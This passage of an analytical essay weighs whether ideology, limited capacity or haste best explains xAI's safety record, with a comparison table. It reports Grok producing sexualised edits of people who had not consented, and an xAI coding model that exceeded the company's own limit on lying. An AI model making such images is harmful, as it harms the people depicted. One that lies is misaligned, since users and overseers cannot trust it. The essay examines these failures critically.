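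This inference has limits, because blocking one kind of request is much easier than testing a model for deception. The restrictions were also incomplete. Reuters reporters who tested Grok later that month still obtained sexualised images of people, even when they told it those people had not consented. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), last updated on 22 January, rated Grok's risk "Unacceptable" and criticised its content moderation and age checks. xAI may have been unable to build a thorough filter quickly, or may have done only enough to reduce the pressure.

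Haste explains little, since xAI could have added a filter to the existing product without delaying a new model. That leaves ideology and the wish to keep users who enjoyed the feature. Either would explain why xAI tied part of the restriction to local law. It may have believed that people should be free to make any legal image, or it may have wanted to lose as few users as possible.

The decision to limit editing to subscribers fits the commercial explanation slightly better, because belief in free expression is no reason to charge for it. X replied that payment helps identify people who abuse the tool. January's events cannot settle the matter, because the legal threat and the bad publicity came at the same time.

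### Comparing the three explanations

The table gives a rough judgement of how likely each finding would be if one explanation were the main one.

| Finding | Ideology | Lack of capacity | Haste | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI published its framework months late | Likely | Likely | Likely | None |
| It released a coding model that broke the limit on lying | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Haste |
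| Safety reports came late or needed correction | Possible | Likely | Likely | Lack of capacity or haste |
| It built filters against biological and chemical weapons | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Haste, weakly |
| Outsiders found no sign of a substantial safety team | Likely | Likely | Likely | None |
| Former staff said Musk equated safety with censorship | Likely | Possible | Possible | Ideology, weakly |
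| Grok edited sexualised images for months, until xAI restricted it within two weeks | Likely | Unlikely | Possible | Ideology, or demand from users |
| xAI withdrew its numerical limits while its models met the limit on lying | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | None clearly; legal exposure fits better |

No single explanation fits every row well. Haste is the best of the three explanations for the coding model, perhaps together with a belief that the model was not dangerous. Haste and a shortage of staff both fit the late and faulty reports, and the evidence does not favor one over the other. Ideology and commercial appeal both explain xAI's decisions about what Grok may produce better than lack of capacity does. If the reasons do differ in this way, more safety staff might let xAI publish its reports on time without making its image tools any stricter.

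Future releases could show whether xAI's reports are late because of haste or lack of capacity. If the reports are late only when a rival launches a model in the same week, haste is the better explanation. If they are also late in other weeks, but arrive on time once xAI hires more testers or accepts outside help, the cause was lack of capacity.

Outsiders could test the ideology explanation by watching whether xAI keeps its image restrictions once regulators lose interest. If xAI lifts them wherever the law allows, ideology and commercial appeal both become more likely explanations. Making the feature free to everyone would suggest ideology, while reserving it for subscribers would suggest that xAI wanted the revenue.
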